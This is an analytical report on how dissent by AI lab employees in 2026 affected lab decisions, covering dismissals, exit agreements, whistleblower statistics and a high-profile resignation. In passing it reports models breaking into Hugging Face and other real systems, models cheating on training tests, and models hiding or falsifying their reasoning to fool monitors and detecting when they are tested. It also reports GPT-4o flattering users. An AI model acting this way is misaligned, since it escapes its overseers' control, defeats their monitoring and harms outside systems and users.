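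Over the next six weeks the labs' leaders went further, at least in what they said. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In September, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reported that both chief executives now wanted a slower pace and that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing. OpenAI also paused parts of its work on frontier models, but *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face breach. In the same period, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time.

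The breach could explain almost all of this even if the statement had no effect. OpenAI disclosed it only days before employees published their request, so it may have alarmed both staff and executives. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) takes the labs' warnings seriously but accepts that critics can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame or seeking rules that suit them. An executive with any of those motives would have been happy to endorse a statement addressed to the government.

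*OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that both labs restricted access to some models but kept developing more powerful ones. President Trump called the proposed slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China.

The statement may still have helped employees by listing hundreds of colleagues who would support an objection. An employee who worries alone can't tell how many there are. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. If they had done so soon afterwards, that would have been better evidence of the statement's influence than their endorsements were.

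### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Some of its testers had doubts about the update. A week later the company published its own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had trained the update using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers, and it later concluded that this had probably weakened the training that kept flattery in check.

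Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and most of the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically report flattery, which OpenAI had no launch test for. OpenAI gave its measurements more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

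OpenAI released the update on 25 April. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In its review, OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and said it should have paid more attention to the testers.

The testers didn't need much courage to object, because OpenAI had asked for their opinion. There is also no sign that managers punished or ignored them. They lost because they had an impression while the other side had numbers. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI was careless without knowing how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they doubted half of all updates, managers could hardly have stopped every one of those.

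The testers' doubts eventually had an effect. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. But it made this promise after the public had shown that the testers were right, and people who worry about losing control of AI can't count on a harmless failure to prove their point within three days.

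### Should the strongest models be released?

By November 2026, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating a far more expensive kind of restraint, withholding their companies' strongest internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people who knew about the debates. They said that many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released. The models were far more powerful than the public ones, and researchers had found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

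The sources gave two technical reasons. First, labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehavior, but the sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

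The employees wanted different things. Some thought researchers could fix the problem. Others wanted the labs to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted them to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits before safety, or thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security.

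Anthropic's point about internal models is a good one, even though it suits a company that sells access to its models. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so keeping it from the public did not protect Hugging Face. Employees who want to prevent that kind of accident would need limits on how labs train, test and use models internally. A ban on release would do more to prevent people from misusing a model than to prevent such accidents.

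It is too early to say whether the labs will do what the employees want. Anthropic's delay is the most concrete action either company mentioned, but the spokesperson did not say that staff had asked for it. Mills's sources were anonymous and may have been more worried than their colleagues, so "many employees" could mean a large minority or most of the research staff. A lab might also hold a model back because it feared lawsuits, theft or the government, and its worried employees would then get the result they wanted without having caused it.

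### When staff pressure is mistaken

Employees can also push a lab in the wrong direction. In an online discussion of Anthropic's governance, one AI safety researcher argued that people in the field often have strong and rather arbitrary opinions about what would be terrible to do, and that it had sometimes been good that Anthropic's staff put little pressure on its leaders. As an example, the researcher said Anthropic had probably been right to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and the world would probably be worse if its employees had resisted more.

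But the same researcher thought the leaders had either been dishonest about whether they would push the frontier or been negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour. The other participant in the exchange replied that employees know a good deal about their company and have a duty to make sure their work isn't supporting something harmful. The two positions are partly compatible, since an employee can have a duty to object and still be wrong. The harder disagreement is over whether a more capable Anthropic makes the world safer, and knowing more about the company's internal politics wouldn't settle that.

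Some officials in Washington complained to Curi that AI companies are inconsistent, opposing a proposal at one point and supporting it at another. A source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. If a lab's negotiators can't be sure that its scientists will accept an agreement, governments have less reason to bargain with them. That could hurt the employees' own cause, because many of them want international arrangements that would require labs to make and keep commitments.

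The complaint doesn't settle the question. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to an agreement it had recently signed with the president. Officials who want light regulation also have a reason to dislike researchers who want more. A company that changes its position after its models break into another company may simply have learned from the incident.

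A better objection is that nobody elected the researchers. Only 3.3% of OpenAI's staff had signed the July statement by the first evening, and the most influential employees are an even smaller group. Their views may be no closer to the public's than the executives' are. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, said that democratic processes rather than individual labs should decide the pace of AI progress. He wanted labs to start by telling the public more about how they train models and use them internally. Employees who demand that kind of openness are using their influence to give other people a say, which is easier to defend than claiming a veto for themselves.

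### What would show that dissent caused a decision?

The fact that a lab did what its employees wanted is not enough. Suppose that bad publicity alone gave Brockman a 60% chance of withholding the second donation, and that complaints from staff raised this to 90%. Of 100 donors in his position, 90 would withhold the money, but 60 of those would have done so without any complaints. The complaints would account for the other 30. So even though they made a large difference to the odds, there would be only a one in three chance that they were decisive in his case. (This assumes that complaints never make a donor more determined to pay.)

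Nobody knows the real percentages, but the most useful evidence for narrowing them down would be a record of what managers planned before anyone objected. The case for employees' influence would be very strong if Brockman had arranged in May to pay the $25 million and cancelled after reading his colleagues' messages, but much weaker if he had told the super PAC in March that he was having second thoughts.

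Researchers could test the effect of dissent by comparing similar decisions within one lab, some that employees contested and some that they didn't notice until later. They would have to include the objections that failed, because employees and journalists have more reason to talk about the ones that seemed to work. Comparing labs could also help, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google faced many of the same political pressures in 2026, but it would be less reliable. A lab that hires worried researchers may also have worried executives, who would make cautious decisions without prompting.

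The debate over unreleased models could show more clearly than any of the earlier cases whether dissent changes what labs do. Suppose a lab set a launch date for a profitable model, then withheld it after its researchers objected, while a rival kept selling something similar. If no new test result, legal threat or government request had emerged in the meantime, the researchers' objections would be the most likely explanation. Outsiders would need the lab's internal messages to confirm this, and they usually see those only after a lawsuit or a leak.

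## What happens to employees who raise concerns?

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three call this a pretext and say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers.

### The dismissals of October 2026

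Balesni and Korbak had worked on OpenAI's investigation of how its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, to examine the incident independently. It let researchers from METR and Redwood Research look at internal records, and METR released a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact inside OpenAI, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni also worked on OpenAI's commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models are doing. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, and her colleagues credit her with coining the word "pacing" used in the July open letter.

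Korbak wrote on X that he learned in a meeting with the head of safety that OpenAI no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. He says OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had said wrong or when. He wrote that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni says he heard something similar in his exit call. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked OpenAI's intellectual property, and says he never shared any.

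Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but that the department didn't.

OpenAI's explanation has been consistent but general. On 1 October it said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broken the trust essential to its work. In a 9 October statement on X, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. It told NPR that each of them had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out",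 according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The three had meanwhile written a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, which they made public on 8 October. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and to continue letting its safety researchers talk openly with researchers elsewhere. Sam Altman had made the promise about evaluators only on 12 September. The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or narrowing its access. They also denied being the source of a 1 September article in The Information about whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model.

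The day before the letter became public, a research leader at OpenAI, whom the company hasn't named, answered it in a memo to staff. The leader "strongly" agreed with the three recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI gave the memo to NPR and said it remained committed to outside evaluators.

The memo doesn't directly contradict what Korbak and Balesni say they were told. Both say OpenAI objected to how, or how much, they talked to outsiders, and neither claims it gave safety concerns as the reason for dismissing them. Both sides could be sincere if the company saw the disclosures as careless and the two men saw them as the safety work they had been hired to do.

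### A job that involves disclosure

Employees whose work involves talking to outsiders are more likely to disclose too much than engineers who never do. Korbak's job was to tell METR about an embarrassing incident at his own company, so he had to keep deciding what METR needed to know and what OpenAI would want to keep secret. ABC News reports the letter's claim that Balesni had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". This is a sensible precaution, but Balesni had to judge what was sensitive, and OpenAI could later disagree.

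Suppose a contact makes 200 decisions about whether to share something, each with a 1% chance of breaking the company's rules. The contact has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of at least one violation and about a 60% chance of two or more. A colleague with the same error rate who makes only five such decisions has about a 5% chance of a violation. If the company searched both their records, it would probably find grounds to dismiss the contact and none to dismiss the colleague, even though they were equally careful.

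Repeated violations, if they happened, would not prove that Korbak or Balesni was reckless, but the nature of the job does not excuse every violation. If one of them had given METR a secret training technique unrelated to the break-in, OpenAI would have had a fair complaint.

A lab could reduce the risk to such employees by agreeing in writing with the evaluator on what the evaluator may see, and by having a second person approve any doubtful disclosure. If OpenAI and METR had such an agreement, comparing it with Korbak's messages would help greatly to resolve his case. METR, which received the messages, declined to comment on the dismissals.

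### What each side has yet to show

OpenAI has not said publicly which rules the three broke, what information was involved or whether anybody was harmed. Employers can have good reasons to say little, such as the privacy of those involved and the risk of a lawsuit. But Korbak says he received no details in private either. Balesni has invited the company to send the three any specific concerns and predicted that it wouldn't.

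The three have not shown that their views on safety caused the dismissals. No recording or written record of the conversations they describe is public, and they have an obvious interest in how people see their departure. Wang's explanation covers why she still had access to the executive's inbox, but not whether she opened it after she stopped needing it. OpenAI's access logs and her request to the IT department could show what happened.

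Proof of a violation would not settle why OpenAI dismissed Wang. The company might have kept someone who made the same mistakes but had never pressed it on safety. If ten other employees had kept access to an inbox they no longer needed and got only a reminder or a warning, Wang's dismissal would look like selective punishment. OpenAI's explanation would be much stronger if it had dismissed all ten, but only the company has the records of such cases.

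Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's report on Hugging Face is a partial exception, since outsiders wrote it. But OpenAI invited them, decided which records they could see and employed the person who answered their questions.

A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) complained that Altman was calling for slower development while allegedly "firing the very people hired to keep us safe". This criticism assumes that the employees were fired for raising concerns, which is disputed. A lab that values its safety staff could still dismiss one of them for misconduct, such as reading someone else's email.

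The dispute had reached Congress by the end of the month. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep a pause on its models in place until independent oversight existed, though a letter from individual members can't force a company to open its records.

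### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Wang wrote that the three were not the first people to leave OpenAI "under suspicious circumstances". In a similar earlier dispute, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information, according to an April 2024 report in The Information. Most of the detail comes from Aschenbrenner, as thezvi cautions in *OpenAI #8*.

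That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or research secrets. He said he showed it to colleagues and a few leaders, then sent it to members of the board after a serious security incident. By his account, human resources then gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

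Later, he said, a company lawyer asked him about his views on AI and whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI. After searching his files, the company accused him of leaking a document on the safety and security measures that future AI would require. He had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he described as normal practice at the time. Before sending it, he had checked it for anything sensitive and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

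An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that they had not led to his departure. She said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, including his description of its security.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that it would have warned him about the document rather than fired him if he hadn't already received a warning over the memo. If that is true, his report to the board led to his dismissal, but by OpenAI's account he would have lost his job anyway. Notes of the meeting would be the best evidence, but neither side has published any.

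Both Balesni and Aschenbrenner say they removed sensitive details before sharing material with outside safety researchers, and that OpenAI then accused them of sharing too much. Two cases don't establish a policy, and OpenAI may have been right both times. But safety researchers often test their ideas on people outside their lab, because few colleagues work on the same problem, so a rule against unauthorised sharing will affect them more often than it affects most other staff.

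### The exit agreements

When OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, it offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed an agreement that included a promise not to criticise the company. He refused. His first equity had not quite vested, so he turned down something he hadn't yet earned, whereas other people who left had to stay silent or lose equity they already owned.

Employees who resign from a lab ordinarily keep their vested equity, but OpenAI's agreements put it at risk. OpenAI's staff then held "profit participation units", which entitled them to part of its profits, rather than ordinary shares. Departing employees had 60 days to sign a general release, giving up legal claims against the company, and could lose all their vested units if they didn't.

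The release came with a non-disparagement agreement that forbade the former employee from ever criticising OpenAI and from revealing that the agreement existed. A person who signed therefore couldn't explain their silence, and outsiders could easily mistake it for approval.

The agreements came to light through Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024 without signing one. He disclosed online that he had given up equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth to stay free to criticise the company. In May, just after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox.

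Altman said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would over a refusal to sign. He said the provision should never have been in the company's documents, that he had not known about it and that he was embarrassed. A few days later, Vox published company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI this power over vested equity and carried Altman's signature. He could have signed them without noticing the clause, so the signature doesn't prove that he lied, but it shows that the provision was part of the company's formal structure and not a mistake by someone in human resources.

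OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whatever they had signed. It released them from their non-disparagement obligations, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, and said it would remove these terms from its standard exit paperwork.

The agreements could have done harm even though OpenAI never enforced them, because the threat of losing equity could keep people quiet without being carried out. If 100 people leave and all of them sign and stay quiet, the company cancels nobody's equity and faces no public criticism. A better way to estimate how much criticism the agreements suppressed is to compare how many former employees spoke in the months after being released from them with how many had spoken before.

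The change left confidentiality agreements in place. In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that such agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. They asked labs to let staff report dangers anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish anyone who went public after those routes had failed.

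Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. This made the accusation hard to assess, but people who say a contract prevents them from disclosing details can't reasonably be expected to give many. The article also placed the letter in a longer history of Meta, Google and Twitter hiring "idealistic workers" to build safeguards into products that might cause harm. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Democrats, wrote to Altman citing the insiders' warnings and his own statements that AI regulation was essential.

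Balesni, Korbak and Wang could criticise OpenAI by name within about a week of losing their jobs, whereas a former employee who did so in early 2024 might have lost a large amount of money. The argument in 2026 was instead about confidentiality, which is harder to reform because labs do need to keep some things secret. For example, instructions for getting round a model's safeguards could be dangerous if they leaked.

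### Thirty whistleblowers in other industries

Disputes at one lab can't show how often people who report wrongdoing face retaliation. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked for patterns in older cases. They drew 30 whistleblowers at random from lists of notable cases kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. They spent an hour and a half to three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports.

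| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

The ranges reflect missing information. Seventeen of the 30 (57%) certainly faced retaliation, and another three may have, which would bring the total to 20 (67%).

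Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but by their final report at least 83% had gone outside it. This is consistent with people trying a manager, getting nowhere and then approaching a regulator or a journalist. Within OpenAI, Aschenbrenner similarly went from colleagues to leaders and then to the board. Concerns that managers promptly fixed would rarely have produced famous whistleblowers, so these cases don't show that internal reporting usually fails.

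The same problem affects all the figures. Beri and Baker point out that their lists contain only well-known cases in which the report succeeded, so they leave out people whom nobody believed and people who decided not to report. Counting only well-known cases could greatly exaggerate the rate of retaliation. Suppose 1,000 employees report problems and 100 suffer for it. If journalists cover one in five of those who suffered and one in fifty of the others, the public will hear of 20 cases with retaliation and 18 without. Retaliation would appear to follow 53% of reports, when the true rate is 10%.

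Counting only successful whistleblowers may bias the figure the other way. If an employer dismisses and discredits a whistleblower early, the story may never become known, and that person will be missing from the lists. These 30 cases don't show which bias is larger, so 57–67% is not an estimate of the risk that an employee at a lab would face.

The cases are more useful for showing what retaliation looks like and what people fear before they report. Harassment was more common than dismissal. This agrees with the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, in which more people feared a bad reputation than losing their job. In 12 of the 17 cases with enough information to judge, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report. Beri and Baker also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks or insomnia.

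Lab employees differ from this group in ways that could make speaking up easier or harder. The whistleblowers were 45 years old on average, and most worked for organisations with more than 10,000 people. A sought-after AI researcher can find another job more easily than a mid-level employee of an energy company. Aschenbrenner, for example, went on to start an investment fund that manages more than $1 billion. But Beri and Baker note that the AI industry is small and tight-knit, so other labs could learn of a person's reputation for disloyalty. Someone who wants to work on safety with the most advanced models has only a handful of possible employers.

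### Have the dismissals silenced anyone?

A chilling effect occurs when employees stay silent after seeing what happened to a colleague who spoke up. Balesni, Korbak and Wang say this is already happening. In their letter, they described colleagues as "afraid to speak" and wrote that abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They probably still have friends at the company, so they may well know how colleagues feel. But they gave no figures, and people who believe their employer treated them unjustly are likely to hear most from colleagues who agree.

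The simple model of speaking up shows how such an effect could work. The employee without shares spoke because objecting was worth 1.0 and the expected loss was only 0.6. If the dismissals lead that employee to raise their estimate of the risk, *r*, from 0.2 to 0.35, the expected loss rises to 1.05 and they stay silent. They might do this even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for dismissing the three, because the decision depends on what the employee believes the risk to be.

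Vague explanations make the problem worse. If staff know only that Wang mishandled information, almost anyone who handles information could imagine being next. People who had never done anything similar would have little cause to worry if they knew that she had repeatedly read an executive's private messages. A lab that has dismissed someone fairly therefore has a reason to explain the decision, at least to its own employees. Where privacy prevents that, it could let a trusted outsider examine the evidence and report whether the penalty matched those in similar cases.

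Evidence of a chilling effect would have to show a change in behaviour. The number of concerns that staff raise each month is an obvious measure, but it can also fall because there are fewer problems, so a comparison with a similar lab would help. If reports at OpenAI dropped by 30% after October while those at the other lab dropped by 10%, the dismissals might explain much of the difference. A rise in the share of anonymous reports from 20% to 50%, with the total unchanged, would mean that employees were still raising concerns but were more afraid to give their names.

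Surveys of lab employees could reveal concerns that nobody reported. They should include separate questions on whether people know about the internal channels and whether they trust them, because the remedies differ. If only 30% of staff know where to take a concern, the lab needs to publicise its channels. If 90% know but only 30% would use them, publicity won't help much. The most useful question may be whether the person has kept quiet about a serious problem in the past year, and why. An independent organisation would have to run the survey, since the people who most distrust their employer are the least likely to answer honestly on its computers. To detect a chilling effect, it would also need answers from before the dismissals.

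Lab employees were cautious well before October. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the June 2024 letter did so anonymously, as did many signatories of the July 2026 statement. The dismissals didn't stop everyone from talking, since Axios still found sources in November for its report on unreleased models. But those sources stayed anonymous, and there is no way to count the people who declined to talk.

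The public evidence therefore doesn't establish that the October dismissals had a chilling effect, though it would be surprising if they had none. Employees who deal with outside evaluators are the most likely to be affected. METR depends on insiders to explain confusing records and to mention things it hasn't thought to ask about. An employee who took Korbak's account seriously might answer each question literally and volunteer nothing. Evaluators could then learn much less from OpenAI's staff, even if the company kept its promise to admit them and gave them access to the same records as before.

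## What does resigning achieve that staying does not?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. His resignation got far more attention than earlier resignations over safety, and several colleagues who stayed said publicly that he was right.

### Why Coxon left

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and only the last four months at Anthropic, although the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) described him as having spent three years "at the lab". He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety.

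"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. He said AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power, and that the people building these systems believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that quotes much of the thread, includes his claim that executives admit their fear in private but "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". He thought Anthropic understood the stakes but raced anyway because it believed nobody else would act responsibly. He wrote that no private company should make this decision, and that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

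*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Coxon's complaint that Anthropic's safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it. He did not accuse the company of faking that work. Coxon told Mills the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that models now routinely detect when researchers are testing them, and that an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped colleagues justify pushing ahead.

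Coxon's case against Anthropic was therefore mainly a prediction about what competition would do to it. That makes it hard to check, since he could be right about next year even if an investigator found every safety procedure in order now. It also concerned future systems. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he doesn't think today's AI is an immediate threat to civilisation, but said colleagues had called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity".

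Leaving gave Coxon an advantage over critics who stay because, as he told Mills, he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He said Anthropic's shares begin to vest after six months, and he gave up all of his by leaving two months before then. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested.

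The sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. He also left so early that he had seen less of Anthropic than a colleague with several years there. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which could benefit if customers or recruits abandoned its closest rival. This conflict of interest looks fairly weak, because he criticised OpenAI just as harshly and a ban on improving models would probably hurt both companies.

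An article in Fortune (2026) complained that such warnings leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Coxon did mention a possible ban, but the suggestion leaves open who would impose it, how they would enforce it abroad and what would end it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he also called on other staff at the labs to rethink their work, which they could do without waiting for a government.

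### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was making a real effort but still lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Stanciuc paraphrases this as Anthropic not being on a path to a solution, which is stronger than what Hubinger wrote. Hubinger's estimate also covers the period to 2036, so it doesn't confirm Coxon's claim about the end of this decade.

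Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution", and two OpenAI safety staff members said in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. Anthropic's official statement mentioned "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

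These replies may have done as much for Coxon's warning as his resignation did. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found them more shocking than the original posts, because former lab employees had made similar claims before. People can dismiss someone who quits as disgruntled or badly informed, but Hubinger's statement that his own employer lacks a plan is harder to dismiss because he stayed and is in charge of the work.

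According to paddo, Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves see others express it, conclude that speaking is safer than they had thought, and speak up too, encouraging still more people. The term fits Marks and Benton better than Hubinger, who had published his pessimism about AI when he joined Anthropic. In the model of speaking up, Coxon's posts would have lowered each colleague's estimate of the risk, *r*, especially once a senior person had agreed without visible punishment.

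The replies are good evidence that Anthropic's researchers can make alarming statements about AI in public, but weaker evidence that staff can say things their managers would dislike. Dario Amodei writes about catastrophic risks himself and the company has warned investors about them, so most of Hubinger's post was compatible with its public position. Marks and Benton went further, because the account they "broadly" endorsed accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, though they may disagree with parts of it. It would be a harder test if an employee publicly opposed a particular model's release or named a commitment the company had broken. Axios's sources were anonymous when it reported in November on staff who thought their labs' unreleased models were unsafe.

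### Amodei's reply

Amodei also mostly agreed, telling CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted by paddo). He said "We need to slow down" in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that aired the same day. He had set out his position in an essay the day before.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that labs must slow the rate at which they improve models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He proposed three steps:

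1. Each lab gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second step would be legally difficult without government support. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon, however, had thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

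The two men could agree about the danger and still reach opposite decisions. Suppose both think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if the labs carry on as they are. If Amodei believes that Anthropic's withdrawal would leave the lead to less careful companies and raise the chance to 12%, he has a reason to continue. If Coxon believes that refusing to take part could help bring about a ban and lower the chance to 8%, he has a reason to leave. Their disagreement is about how rivals and governments would respond, so better measurements of how dangerous the models are wouldn't settle it.

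It also limits what safety-minded employees can achieve by persuading their chief executive. Amodei already accepts much of what they say about the risks and has the authority to slow Anthropic's research, but he has chosen to wait for other companies and governments before making the largest changes. An employee who wants Anthropic to stop first would have to change Amodei's mind about competition, and Coxon's experience of the company led him to think this unlikely.

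Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wants to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon made a similar complaint about private companies. Outside evaluators partly address this complaint because they can reveal whether a lab keeps its promises, but Amodei's first step doesn't let them decide how fast the lab should go.

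### What changed afterwards

The labs already had strong reasons to change before Coxon resigned at the end of the summer. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that, within about a week of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that its own models had also broken into real computer systems. Before Coxon left, both companies had paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, and Anthropic had said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

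Amodei's essay appeared four days after the resignation, but he gave two older reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, including at Anthropic. The second was that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face as a coordinated group. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

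Amodei's explanation isn't conclusive, because a chief executive has some reason not to credit a critic who has just quit. But four days is a short time to prepare a three-step plan, and paddo says the essay had a coordinated launch involving four chief executives, which suggests Anthropic had started work on it earlier. Coxon may still have affected when Amodei published the essay or how strongly he worded it.

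The measures that followed also match the incidents better than they match Coxon's demands. Letting outsiders inspect how labs train and test their models was a sensible response to these escapes. Sam Altman promised outside evaluators at OpenAI on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's evaluators had started work by November. He now proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without effective human control. But he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", adding that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

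paddo's verdict is that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". This is too harsh as a description of Anthropic's policy, because evaluators with an employee's access can find and report embarrassing problems. It may be right about the resignation itself, since Anthropic would probably have admitted the evaluators anyway.

The effect on public debate is easier to see. By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so fewer people actually read it, but the difference is still very large. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the thread "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though paddo notes he was already drafting it.

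Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had given much the same warning. According to Fortune, the differences this time were the reach and the political climate. paddo instead attributes the reach to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon said. Both explanations are plausible, and the timing doesn't help distinguish them, because the replies began within hours and the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. The summer's incidents could also have made both the public more receptive and the colleagues more willing to reply.

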